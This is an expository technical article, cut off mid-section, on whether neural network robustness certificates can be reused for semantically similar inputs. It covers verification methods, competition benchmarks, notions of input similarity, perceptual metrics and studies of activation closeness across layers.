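# Transfer of neural network verification results between semantically similar inputs

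## What is verified about a single input

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to show that a trained network behaves as required on every input in a stated set, whereas testing checks only the individual inputs that are run. Most proofs cover one reference input, such as a photograph of a cat, and every slightly altered version of it. Such a proof can take a machine less than a second or more than a day, and it holds only for that photograph and its altered versions. Transfer means trying to reuse the result, or some of the work behind it, for a second input with much the same meaning, such as another photograph of the same cat or, for text, a paraphrase of the original sentence.

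### The network, the region and the certificate

Much of the literature studies feed-forward classifiers built from ReLU neurons. A network of this kind is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies the list of numbers it receives by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each result, and sets every negative result to zero. That last operation is the ReLU, short for rectified linear unit. If z₁ is the input and zᵢ is the list of numbers that enters layer i, then

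zᵢ₊₁ = max(Wᵢzᵢ + bᵢ, 0).

The final layer skips the max and gives one score per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score.

A layer's activation vector is the list of values its neurons take for a given input. A cut after layer k divides the network into a prefix (the layers up to and including k) and a suffix (the layers after k). The prefix turns an input into layer k's activation vector, and the suffix turns that vector into scores. Comparing two inputs "inside" the network always means comparing their activation vectors at such a cut.

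The margin is the score of the predicted class minus the highest score of any other class. If a photograph scores 7.1 for cat, 5.4 for dog and 2.0 for fox, the margin is 1.7. The prediction changes only if the margin falls to zero.

A verification query also needs a set of inputs, the input region, which is usually every point within a distance ε of the reference input. The most common distance is the largest change in any single value, so ε = 8/255 lets each pixel change independently by up to 8 of its 255 brightness steps. Local robustness is the property that the network gives every point in the region the same class, though that class may be wrong. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of the field, describes the verification task as finding the smallest margin in the region. If the smallest margin is above zero, the class never changes, and the verifier can issue a certificate, a result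 that guarantees the stated property for every point in the region. A point with a negative margin is a counterexample, which disproves the property.

### How a verifier gets its answer

Interval propagation, the method that needs the least computation, starts with a lower and an upper limit for each input value and passes both through the network layer by layer. To compute the lower limit of a result, it uses the input's lower limit where the weight is positive and the input's upper limit where the weight is negative. The limits at each layer form a box that contains every activation vector the input region can produce. Boxes and other simple shapes used this way are called abstract states. If the lowest possible cat score in the output box is above the highest possible score of every other class, the proof is complete.

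The box computed by interval propagation is usually too big, as a small example from *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) shows. Two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each lie between −1 and 1. One layer computes y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂, and the next computes z = y₁ + y₂. Since z equals 2x₁, it stays between −2 and 2. Interval propagation correctly bounds y₁ and y₂ between −2 and 2, but it treats them as if they could reach their extremes together, so it bounds z between −4 and 4. If the margin were z + 3, its true minimum would be 1 and the network would be robust, but interval propagation would give a lower bound of −1 and could not certify it.

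Zonotopes partly fix this. A zonotope writes each neuron's value as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns, so x₂ remains the same variable in y₁ and y₂ and cancels, but a zonotope cannot represent the bend in a ReLU exactly. The bend has no effect on a neuron whose computed interval lies wholly above or below zero, because the ReLU then either passes the value on or outputs zero. An unstable neuron, whose interval includes values on both sides of zero, needs a shape somewhat larger than the true set of values. Linear-bound methods such as CROWN lose precision in a similar way. For a neuron whose input lies between l < 0 and u > 0, they bound the ReLU from above by the straight line u(x − l)/(u − l). For l = −1 and u = 1, that line has the value 0.5 at x = 0, where the ReLU gives 0. Such errors accumulate over many layers.

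All these methods are sound, meaning they never report a false property as proved. They are also incomplete, since a failure may mean that the network is not robust or only that the shapes were too loose. A complete verifier can determine whether the property holds, given enough time. Branch and bound picks an unstable neuron, considers its "on" and "off" cases separately, computes tighter bounds for each, and repeats until every case is decided. Mixed-integer programming represents the same on/off choices as variables that can only be 0 or 1 and passes the whole problem to a general solver. *E-Globe* (2026) notes that both approaches must in principle examine all activation patterns, or possible combinations of on and off neurons. With n unstable neurons, there can be 2ⁿ patterns.

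Exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Li and colleagues add that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee to certify even a fixed fraction of the radius that a complete method would. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) asserts that any complete verifier needs exponential time on some families of networks. Taken literally, this would prove that P ≠ NP, which is still an open question, so it is safer to read it as what most experts expect.

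Randomized smoothing instead classifies by majority vote over many noisy copies of the input. The size of the majority yields a certified radius, a distance from the input within which the predicted class provably does not change. Because the vote is a sample, the guarantee holds with a chosen high probability, such as 99.9%. It applies to the voting classifier, not the underlying network. *E-Globe* groups smoothing with heuristic searches such as gradient attacks. Li and colleagues' label, "probabilistic verification", fits better because smoothing provides an error bound, while a failed attack does not.

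A Lipschitz constant L bounds how far apart two outputs can be, without the need to follow a region through the network. For every pair of inputs x and x′, the distance between f(x) and f(x′) is at most L times the distance between x and x′. Multiplying the largest possible stretch of each layer gives a valid L, but often one that is larger than necessary. In the example above, if distance is measured by the largest change in any value, each of the two steps can double it, so the product is 4, although z = 2x₁ can only double it. This bound is loose for the same reason the intervals are.

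### What verifiers can handle now

The best current evidence on size comes from Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, who ran thirteen tools on common hardware. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound and adds mixed-integer programming for smaller networks. Its results on five of the benchmarks:

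| Networks | Parameters | Queries | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| CIFAR-100 residual networks | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet residual network | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

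Parameter count is a poor guide to difficulty. Every query on the largest network was resolved, but some of them alter a single pixel in an input of about 150,000 values, which probably leaves most neurons stable. The transformers are about two thousand times smaller, yet 77 of their queries remained unresolved after 100 seconds each. Another tool, ACT, reported proving all 200 transformer queries. That result needs confirmation because the benchmark's designers had removed nearly every query with a known counterexample, and they warn that the benchmark may fail to expose unsound tools.

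Exact search helps much more on some networks than on others. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that runs an attack and then bound propagation with no splitting, proved 54 queries about collision-avoidance networks of 13,000 parameters, while complete tools proved 139. On malware classifiers, SuperSimple proved 120 and complete tools proved 121. There is no equally recent comparison for smoothing. An older table by Li and colleagues listed smoothing as scaling to ImageNet and complete methods only to CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny images, but that limit on complete methods is clearly out of date.

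In practice, memory limits verification well before arithmetic does. Vorobyov and Ilyushin point out that standard tools must fit the weights and the matrices of bounds on one graphics processor, and that a single layer of 262,144 neurons with 4,096 inputs takes about 4 GB for its weights alone. These tools cannot handle most language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends single-input findings to small neighbourhoods on GPT-2 (124 million parameters), but its method inflates the bounds by a safety multiplier and checks the choice of multiplier against sampled points, so the certificates have decent empirical support but no sound proof. At a multiplier of 2.0, the check found no false certificates in 450 cases, and the headline share certified at radius 0.002 dropped from 54% to 40%.

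Software that implements a sound method can still return wrong answers. Eight of the thirteen tools in the competition, including the winner, returned at least one answer that Ladner and colleagues marked as incorrect or as lacking a valid counterexample. They also note that many verification algorithms assume exact real arithmetic, while networks run in rounded floating-point numbers.

### Why a second photograph falls outside

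The regions in these queries are tiny. In the transformer benchmark, each pixel may change by up to 1/255 of the brightness range, and the more demanding CIFAR-10 queries allow 8/255, about 3%. Darkening a photograph by 5% changes a near-white pixel by 12/255 or 13/255, which puts the picture outside even the larger region. Photographing the scene again from a slightly different angle changes thousands of pixels by far more. One benchmark in the competition does cover camera movement, but only movements of the order of a hundredth of a millimetre or a four-thousandth of a degree.

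Sentences raise the same difficulty. For the sentence classifiers in the table, the designers generated variants of each sentence (misspellings, changed words, whole rewordings), turned each variant into a vector of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box around the results. They then tried to prove that every point in the box gets the right class. This failed for 662 of the 1,080 boxes, although the counterexample found in each box need not correspond to any real paraphrase. The other 418 proofs cover only the points in their boxes, and a rewording that the generator never produced may well fall outside them.

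So a user who wants certificates for ten thousand photographs has to run ten thousand queries, which can take a lot of machine time. The competition report describes a trial of 60,000 robustness queries on six image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per query. Of these, 2,994 ran out of time, using about 35 days of machine time without producing an answer. Such long running times are a reason to look for parts of one proof that can be reused in the next.

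### What might carry over

Three different things could pass from photograph A to photograph B, and a mistaken judgement of similarity has a different price for each.

One thing that can be transferred is the conclusion. Someone proves that the network classifies every point near input A as "cat", then declares the same for every point near input B without running a verifier on B. If B is not similar enough to A in the way that matters, the certificate for B is false.

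Computation can also transfer. The verifier still has to establish the result for B, but it skips part of the work by reusing something it computed for A, such as a stored region at a hidden layer for which the remaining layers have already been verified. Before skipping anything, the verifier checks that the stored result covers B. If the check fails, it does the full calculation, so a failed check only adds time.

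The last is a statistical expectation. If a verifier certified 93 out of 100 photographs drawn from some collection, it can probably certify another photograph from the same collection. This is a claim about a rate. It depends on how the photographs were drawn, and it does not guarantee anything about B in particular.

### The argument from similarity

The case for carrying over the conclusion itself usually runs in three steps.

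1. Inputs that are similar in meaning lie close together under some measurable distance.
2. Inputs that lie close together produce close activation vectors at some layer.
3. If two inputs have close activation vectors and one has the verified property, the other has it too.

Therefore inputs that are similar in meaning share the verified property.

The argument is valid only if each step holds for every pair and the quantities match. Premise 1 must specify a distance and a number δ such that all pairs counted as similar lie within δ of each other. It must also give a test of similarity other than the network's own output, or the argument is circular. Premise 2 must use the same distance and give a number η such that any two inputs within δ of each other have activation vectors within η of each other at layer k. A Lipschitz constant L for the prefix gives η = Lδ, but this η may be too large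 to be useful. Li and colleagues describe Lipschitz bounds as loose for typical networks, though they can be tight for networks specially trained to keep them small.

Premise 3 leaves out the most, because local robustness is a property of a whole region and B's activation vector describes only the point at its centre. For example, a network could have a single input t, a prefix that computes h = 10·max(t, 0), and a suffix that gives the margin 0.5 − h. The inputs A (t = −0.1) and B (t = 0) have identical activation vectors, because both give h = 0. Within a radius of 0.1 around A, t never rises above 0, so the margin stays at 0.5 and A is locally robust. Within the same radius around B, t can reach 0.1, where h is 1 and the margin is −0.5, so B is not locally robust.

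No tolerance η makes the premise valid in that form, because the distance between the activation vectors is already zero. The premise must instead be a containment between sets, meaning that every activation vector the region around B can produce lies in a set from which the suffix provably gives the required class.

An average distance between similar inputs cannot establish that a particular input is safe. Suppose the suffix is safe for activation vectors up to a distance of 2 from a reference, and similar inputs lie 1.2 from it on average. The average would be 1.2 if 95% of them were at distance 1 and 5% were at distance 5, outside the verified range, but it would not identify which inputs were in that 5%. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* raises the same objection to the common inference that a model is robust because an attack found no counterexample, since a failed heuristic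 search does not establish anything about all points. The competition included a set of 60 queries with some counterexamples deliberately hidden from standard attacks. SuperSimple's attack found none of them, while α,β-CROWN found 45.

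## What it means for two inputs to be similar

The first premise of the argument holds that inputs with similar meanings lie close together under some measurable distance. Whether that is true depends on what "similar" means, and researchers use the word in at least five senses:

- The numbers that encode the two inputs differ little. Verifiers usually measure this by the largest change in any one value, or by the Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
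- A named transformation turns one input into the other, such as a rotation of up to 10 degrees, a change of brightness, or the replacement of words by listed synonyms.
- A trained network maps the two inputs to nearby vectors, called embeddings.
- People judge that the two inputs mean the same.
- Both inputs belong to the same class, such as "dog".

Four awkward pairs separate these senses. The table gives each sense's verdict on whether the pair is similar.

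| Sense | Photo shifted by one pixel | Digit edited into another digit | Sentence with "not" added | Two unlike dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small norm distance | No | Often yes | Depends on the encoding | No |
| Named transformation | Yes, if shifts are listed | No | No | No |
| Close embeddings | Usually | Uncertain | Often yes | Depends on the threshold |
| Same meaning to people | Yes | No | No | No |
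| Same class | Yes | No | Depends on the classes | Yes |

### Where norm distance goes wrong

Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel is hardly noticeable, but if the photograph contains a sharp vertical edge between black and white, every pixel along that edge switches from one to the other. The largest change in a pixel value is then 255/255, whereas a demanding verification query allows 8/255. If the edge runs the full height of a colour image 224 pixels tall, with values from 0 to 1, the Euclidean distance between the original and shifted images is √(224 × 3), or about 26.

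Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, replaced the goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, producing an image at a Euclidean distance of 19 from the original. Random noise of the same size was imperceptible. If both distances use the same pixel scale, the replacement is a smaller change by this measure than the one-pixel shift.

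The shift is a counterexample to the premise that similar inputs are close, and the pineapple is one to the converse, that close inputs are similar. The argument for transfer doesn't use the converse, but anyone who wants local robustness relies on it, because a network that is robust across a region where the right answer changes must be wrong somewhere in that region.

One certified network classified handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, with a proof that for 87% of test images no change of up to 0.4 per pixel could alter its correct answer. One of the researchers edited 50 digits by hand within that limit, trying to turn each into a different digit, and 40 people then labelled a mixture of edited and untouched images. For 88% of the hand-edited digits, at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a new digit. The network's label matched theirs on only 12% of them. On 100 edits made by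 an automated method, the network kept its original label 96% of the time and matched the human label 63% of the time. The proof was correct, but the region over which it guaranteed a single answer included images that people read as different digits.

A limit of 0.4 is about 102/255, far above the radii in most image queries. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was then the only image task on which networks were robust to changes that large. For natural images, they cite studies in which a change of 16/255 made a cat look like a shower curtain print and a change of 25/255 reliably fooled people on CIFAR-10. A change of up to 8/255 therefore probably doesn't alter what most photographs show, though this conclusion rests on the attacks people have tried.

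A better distance could in principle avoid both failures. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with human labels if every input lies closer to all inputs with its own label than to any input with a different one. They prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task. Given an aligned distance and one labelled example of each class, a program could label any new input correctly by finding the nearest example, so the network would be unnecessary. The result does not rule out a distance that guarantees only that inputs within some small δ of each other share a label.

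### Sentences, transformations and classes

Inserting "not" before "safe" in the sentence "It is safe to take these tablets with wine" reverses the advice but leaves the nine original words unchanged. An embedding that averages word vectors would move by only a tenth of the distance between the old average and the vector for "not". A paraphrase such as "Wine will do you no harm while you are on this medication" replaces nearly every word, so its embedding could be much farther from the original. Modern sentence encoders take word order into account and should do better, but their construction does not guarantee that sentences with opposite meanings will have distant embeddings.

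Paraphrase generators can also change a sentence's meaning. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, study a chatbot that must recognise when a user asks whether it is human. The language model Vicuna reworded the message "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which is no longer a question about whether the chatbot is human. If the new sentence's embedding falls inside the verified region, the proof guarantees that the network will misclassify it. Casadio and colleagues call this an embedding error. It is one form of what they call the embedding gap, the mismatch between a geometric region of sentence vectors and the set of sentences with the intended meaning. A more basic form of the gap is that most points in a verified region correspond to no sentence.

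Defining similarity by a list of named transformations excludes negation, as long as it isn't on the list, and also accounts for the shifted photograph. In *TSS*, Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2021) write a transformation as a function φ(x, α), where x is the image and α is a parameter such as an angle. One number can then describe thousands of pixel changes, and two images that are far apart in norm can be close in α. Networks often handle such pairs badly. For example, random brightness changes within ±40% cut the accuracy of a strong ImageNet classifier from 74.4% to 21.8%. However, somebody has to write the list and choose the ranges, and a bad choice can let in changes of meaning. A 6 rotated by 180 degrees becomes a 9, and "sound" can replace "safe" in "a safe investment" but not in "a safe distance".

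Belonging to the same class is much too broad a criterion for transferring a proof. A photo of a chihuahua on a sofa and a photo of a Great Dane in a field both show dogs, but that doesn't mean their pixels, activation vectors or margins are similar. The network may classify the first correctly with a wide margin and misclassify the second.

Human judgement is the standard for the other senses of similarity, but it doesn't supply one fixed scale either. According to *CLPIPS* (2026), existing image metrics agree only moderately with people's rankings when the task is to regenerate an image from a prompt. One reason is that a single scale cannot reflect whether a user cares most about colour, composition, content or style. In *Features of Similarity* (1977), the psychologist Amos Tversky questioned whether human judgements of similarity behave like distances at all. For faces, countries and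 personalities, he thought comparing features described similarity better than measuring distance between points.

### Why a chain of resemblances cannot carry a proof

Similarity of meaning is not transitive, so A can resemble B and B can resemble C without A resembling C. For example, if someone darkens a photograph by 1% of the brightness range a hundred times, each version looks like the one before it, but the last is black.

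If every point of a set S has the verified property, then so does every point of any set R inside S. Because containment is transitive, every point of any set inside R also has the property, and so on through a chain of containments of any length.

A distance that obeys the triangle inequality allows limited chaining, because the distance from A to C is at most the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. A certificate with a radius of 8/255 therefore covers a chain of eight steps of 1/255 each, but a ninth step may leave the region. The same is true of transformations whose parameters add up. A proof that covers brightness shifts of up to 0.1 covers two successive shifts of 0.05 but not three. In both cases, the verifier has to compare the total with the proved range. Measuring directly from A to C works at least as well, since the direct distance is never larger than the sum.

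Many learned distances violate the triangle inequality. A common example is one minus the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. If three embeddings lie in a plane at 0, 60 and 120 degrees, each neighbouring pair is 0.5 apart, so the triangle inequality would limit the outer pair to 1, but their distance is 1.5. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, point out that taking the square root of this distance makes it satisfy the inequality. The neighbours are then about 0.71 apart and the outer pair about 1.22, within the limit of 1.41.

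### When the network under test defines similarity

The verifier already has the network's activation vectors, but using them to measure similarity can hide errors, because the measure inherits the network's mistakes. Suppose a sentence classifier has learned to ignore "not". Its activation vectors for the safe and unsafe tablet sentences are then identical, so the distance between them is zero and they count as similar. The classifier also gives them the same class, so a check that similar inputs get the same class passes despite the error.

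Measuring similarity by distance between activation vectors also hides the opposite error. If an invisible change to a photograph moves its activation vector far away, the altered copy no longer counts as similar, so the specification excludes the input on which the network fails.

Using a second network removes the strict circularity, but the two networks may share errors if they learned from the same data. The second network can also be attacked. *LipSim* (Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) tested DreamSim, a metric that combines three image encoders and was then the closest match to human judgement. The test used the NIGHTS dataset, in which people see a reference image and pick which of two variants is more like it. DreamSim agreed with people's choices 96.2% of the time, but only 0.9% of the time after an attack that moved the reference image by a Euclidean distance of at most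 2.

### Separate metrics with proved bounds

Ghazanfari and colleagues responded with LipSim, a metric whose stability they could prove. Its encoder f has a Lipschitz constant of 1 and produces vectors of length 1, and the distance between two images is d(x₁, x₂) = 1 − f(x₁)·f(x₂). For any change δ to the first image,

|d(x₁ + δ, x₂) − d(x₁, x₂)| ≤ ‖δ‖,

where ‖δ‖ is the Euclidean size of the change. The left side equals the absolute value of the product of f(x₁ + δ) − f(x₁) with f(x₂). The first vector has length at most ‖δ‖ because of the Lipschitz constant, and the second has length 1.

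Tuning for the guarantee reduces accuracy. The version tuned most strongly for robustness agreed with people on 82.9% of NIGHTS choices. It was both correct and certified on 66.4% for changes up to 36/255 in Euclidean distance, and on 23.5% for changes up to 108/255, or about 0.42. Ghazanfari and colleagues also reported 61.8% under attack at a distance of 3 for a less strongly tuned version, but Croce and colleagues later measured 46.6% for what seems to be the same version. The later result lowers the empirical score but not the certified ones, because a stronger attack can't break a valid proof.

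The best metrics without a certificate match human judgments much more closely. Croce and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP, an encoder of images and text, on attacked images. One of their metrics matched people's judgments 92.3% of the time without an attack and 78.5% of the time under attack at the same distance of 3. In a test that identified pornographic images by their nearest labelled neighbour, another of their metrics recognised 92.2% of them, compared with 65.8% for a version of LipSim.

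More recent work certifies a yes-or-no match instead of a graded distance. A perceptual hash is a short code designed so that copies of the same picture get nearly the same code, and platforms use such hashes to find known illegal images. *CertPHash* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained a hash network with bounds from a verifier. For changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, it certified that 100% of test images still matched their originals and that 95% could not collide with another image in the set. With ordinary training on attacked images, the figures were 0.01% and 0%. The collision figure matters because a hash that gave every picture the same code would also match every altered image to its original.

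Sun, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Double Down on Defense*, added certificates to eight existing hashes without retraining them. Their system, DualShield, applies randomized smoothing to the match decision by adding noise to both the new image and the stored one. It gives a certified Euclidean radius of about 0.3, which covers changes to the new image but not to the stored one. Sun and colleagues tested rotations, crops and colour changes but did not certify them.

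All these guarantees limit the change in a metric's output in terms of the norm distance between inputs, so the shifted photograph is a problem for them too. Its Euclidean distance from the original is 26, about sixty times LipSim's largest reported certified radius. LipSim's general bound still applies, but it only limits the change in d to 26, which is uninformative because d can never exceed 2.

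A bound on a metric's stability doesn't show that the metric captures similarity in meaning. An encoder that sent every image to the same unit vector would satisfy LipSim's inequality while treating all images as identical. The link to meaning comes from training. LipSim was trained to imitate DreamSim and then on human choices, and CertPHash was trained on the codes of existing hashes, so errors in those sources can carry over. Human choices like those in NIGHTS also show only which of two pictures is closer to a third, not the distance at which the meaning changes, so someone still has to set a threshold.

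### What a verifier can use as a specification

A verifier needs either a finite list of inputs or a set defined by a formula that it can bound. Norm distance meets this requirement directly. So does a named transformation with a stated range, although rotation and scaling need extra care because they blend neighbouring pixels. Synonym substitution gives a finite list. Four choices for each of five words produce 1,024 sentences, and a program can run the network on all of them.

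A learned distance d can also define a region containing every x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ τ for some threshold τ. Because d is computed by a network, a verifier could in principle encode it alongside the network under test. The result would be sound for that region, but the region may contain very strange inputs. Croce and colleagues adjusted a grey image until its ordinary CLIP embedding resembled that of a real photograph, but the image looked like noise. The same process produced recognisable pictures with their robust version of CLIP. Robust CLIP is therefore a more sensible basis for a region, but there is still no proof that everything inside has the same meaning.

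A verifier needs a formula that defines which inputs count as similar, and human judgement does not supply one. People can label samples from a proposed region, which may show that the region was badly chosen or help estimate how often the meaning changes within it, but they cannot label every point. Defining similar inputs as members of the same class has the same problem, because a formula that identified every picture of a dog would already be a perfect dog classifier.

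## Evidence that similar inputs produce similar activations

Fischer, Sprecher and colleagues (2021) state in *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* that when a network processes two similar-looking handwritten digits, their activation vectors get closer in Euclidean distance from layer to layer. If this is true in general, it matters less that no simple distance between inputs measures how similar they are in meaning. Two photographs of a cat could differ in thousands of pixels and still produce nearly the same activations by the time they reach the network's later layers.

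Fischer and colleagues describe this as an observation and give no distances. They use it to explain why the abstract state of one input region often contains that of another at a later layer. They also offer a simpler explanation, that the shapes become looser with depth and so are more likely to contain each other. They present the whole account as a conjecture. They cite two influential papers for the claim that similar inputs grow closer with depth, but neither paper measured the distance between such inputs across layers.

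Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained an eight-layer network on 1.2 million photographs. For five test images, they show the six training images whose activation vectors at the last hidden layer (4,096 values each) were nearest to the test image's vector. The matches included dogs and elephants in a variety of poses, and their pixels were generally not close to those of the test image.

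This search found similar images by looking for close activations, but the argument for transfer requires that similar images have close activations. A search through 1.2 million photographs can return six correct matches for an elephant even if hundreds of other elephant photographs have activations far from the query's. The search also used a single layer, so it can't show whether the activations of similar images become closer in deeper layers.

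Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, compared the images that most strongly activate a single neuron with those that most strongly activate a random combination of neurons. They found no difference in kind between the two sets, which suggests that meaning is spread over the whole activation vector. They did not compare distances between pairs of images. The paper also reported adversarial examples, in which a tiny change to an image alters the predicted class. These count against the premise that similar inputs produce similar activations.

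### Measuring closeness at a layer

Each layer's activations have their own scale, so Euclidean distances at two layers are not directly comparable. Suppose inputs A and B are similar, C is unrelated to both, and each layer has two neurons. The table gives the three inputs' activation vectors at layer 1 and two possible sets of vectors at layer 2.

| | A | B | C | A to B | A to C | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
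| Layer 1 | (6, 8) | (6, 10) | (14, 2) | 2 | 10 | 0.2 |
| Layer 2, everything shrinks | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 1) | (1.4, 0.2) | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Layer 2, only B moves closer to A | (6, 8) | (6, 8.5) | (14, 2) | 0.5 | 10 | 0.05 |

When everything shrinks, A ends up ten times closer to both B and C, which doesn't help a verifier. Suppose the rest of the network gives the right class for every vector within 1.5 of A at layer 1. B is outside that range, at a distance of 2. After the shrinkage, the safe range is 0.15 and B is still outside it, at 0.2. If B alone moves closer to A, the safe range stays at 1.5 and B falls inside it.

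Rescaling the weights of a ReLU network can produce this shrinkage without changing any prediction. Multiplying a layer's weights and constants by 0.1 makes its outputs ten times smaller, because max(0.1v, 0) = 0.1·max(v, 0). Multiplying the next layer's weights by 10 then restores the original values in all later layers. A fall in Euclidean distance is therefore uninformative without something to compare it with.

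The ratio in the last column compares similar pairs with random pairs at the same layer. Comparing them with pairs from the same class is a stricter test. If activations for two photographs of the same cat are no closer than those for photographs of any two cats, the layer's activations reflect the class, but there is no evidence that they reflect finer similarity.

Most of the studies of language models described below use cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It equals 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Because it ignores length, shrinking every vector has no effect on it. A verifier can't ignore length, however. The vectors (3, 4) and (9, 12) have a cosine similarity of 1 but lie 10 apart. Even if two vectors have the same length r, a cosine similarity of c corresponds to a Euclidean distance of

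r√(2 − 2c).

A similarity of 0.9 means a distance of about 45% of the vectors' length, and even a similarity of 0.99 means a distance of 14%.

Cosine similarity needs a baseline too. ReLU outputs are never negative, so two activation vectors taken after a ReLU can't have a cosine similarity below 0, and unrelated inputs can score far above 0. In the layer 1 row, A and B have a cosine similarity of 0.99, while A and C, which are unrelated, have 0.71.

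### Distorted images and human judgement

Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, tested whether distances between activation vectors match human judgements of similarity. They took patches of photographs, 64 pixels square, and made two altered versions of each. Some alterations were simple, such as blur, noise, shifts and compression, and others came from neural networks or from real programs that sharpen or colour images. People then chose which version was closer to the original, making about 484,000 choices.

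To compare two image patches, Zhang and colleagues ran both through a network and recorded the activations at several layers. At each position, they scaled the activation vectors to length 1 and computed the squared Euclidean distance between the two patches' vectors. They averaged these distances over positions and summed the averages over layers. Because of the scaling, the result is equivalent to a cosine distance.

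| Method of choosing the closer version | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Euclidean distance between pixels | 63.2% |
| SSIM, an older formula for image similarity | 63.1% |
| FSIM, another such formula | 63.8% |
| VGG activations | 67.0% |
| SqueezeNet activations | 68.6% |
| AlexNet activations | 68.9% |
| A typical person | 73.9% |

Guessing would score 50%. The three networks, all trained to classify photographs, closed between a third and a half of the gap between pixel distance's score and a typical person's. A method that always picked the majority's choice would score higher than a typical person, so the human score is not a strict upper limit.

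Networks with random weights did much worse than trained ones and only slightly better than the older formulas. Networks trained without labels, on tasks such as solving jigsaw puzzles made from images, did about as well as the classifiers. Scores were lower on the output of real image-processing programs, where the three classifiers scored 62.6% to 65.0%. Reweighting their activations to fit human choices raised the scores by 0.3 to 1.5 percentage points, but retraining all the weights on those choices lowered the scores on real programs.

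This is good evidence that trained networks rank distorted copies better than pixel comparisons do. It is much weaker evidence about a second photograph of the same cat, because every comparison involved altered versions of one patch, and Zhang and colleagues deliberately used small patches to keep attention on low-level appearance. As with NIGHTS, only the order of the two distances counts. A network would get a perfect score if the closer version always lay at distance 50 and the other at 51, even if the suffix were safe only up to a distance of 2.

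Good performance on low-level judgements may not require learned features. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric*, Severo, Theis and Ballé (2023) proposed a metric that uses no neural network or training and instead computes an embedding for each image by solving a weighted least-squares problem. Goodfellow and colleagues had argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) that adversarial examples undermine the use of distance between activations as a proxy for perceptual distance.

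### Collapse in the last layer

The clearest evidence that activations draw together comes from image classifiers late in training. Practitioners often keep training a network after it classifies almost every training image correctly. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) measured activations in the last hidden layer during this phase. They trained 480 networks, covering three architectures, seven image datasets and a range of learning rates. For each of the 21 combinations of architecture and dataset, they reported on the network with the lowest final test error.

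Their measure compares the spread of activation vectors within each class with the spread of the class averages. If Σ_W is the covariance within classes, Σ_B the covariance between class averages and C the number of classes, the measure is

Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†)/C,

where Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix and † denotes a generalised inverse. With a single neuron, this is the variance within classes divided by the variance of the class averages, and then by C. For two equally large classes with averages of −1 and 1 and a variance of 0.01 within each, it equals 0.01/1/2, or 0.005. Multiplying every activation by 10 changes the two variances to 1 and 100, but the measure stays at 0.005. It therefore can't fall merely because all the activations shrink.

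The measure fell during training and kept falling well after the training error had reached roughly zero. Papyan and colleagues call this pattern neural collapse. The activation vectors of each class gather around their average, and the class averages spread out until they are equally far apart. With ten classes, the cosine similarity between any two averages, measured from the overall average, approaches −1/9. The network's decision also approaches choosing the class whose average activation vector is nearest.

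All of this spread was measured on training images, but a user usually wants to transfer a proof to a new image. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that neural collapse does not occur on test images for a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10.

Papyan and colleagues' accuracy figures support the same conclusion. If a network chooses the class whose average activation is nearest, any image it misclassifies must be nearer to the wrong class's average than to its own. At the end of training, their CIFAR-10 ResNet misclassified about 11% of test images, and their three ImageNet networks misclassified between 36% and 50%. The ImageNet networks are weak by current standards, partly because they had only 600 training images per class, but nearly all the images they misclassified must still have been nearer to another class's average than to their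 own.

Neural collapse would also produce similar activations for images that share only a class, such as the chihuahua on the sofa and the Great Dane in the field. It happens at the end of the network, where only one matrix multiplication remains before the scores, so a verifier that found a match there would already have done nearly all of its computation.

### Paraphrases, translations and rewritten code

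At each layer, a language model produces one activation vector per token (a word or a piece of one). A sentence of 9 tokens and a paraphrase of 12 therefore produce different numbers of vectors, and their activations must be reduced to the same size before the Euclidean distance between them can be computed. *LinguaMap* (2026) averages all the token vectors in a prompt to get a single vector. It then computes the cosine similarity between the averages for an English prompt and its translation at every layer, and takes the mean and standard deviation over many pairs.

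Averaging activations across tokens discards information that later layers use. Two tokens with values 5 and −5 have the same average as two tokens with value 0, but the next layer receives very different inputs. Other studies compare only the last token's vector, which leaves out earlier tokens that later layers also use. A verifier would have to bound the activations of every token.

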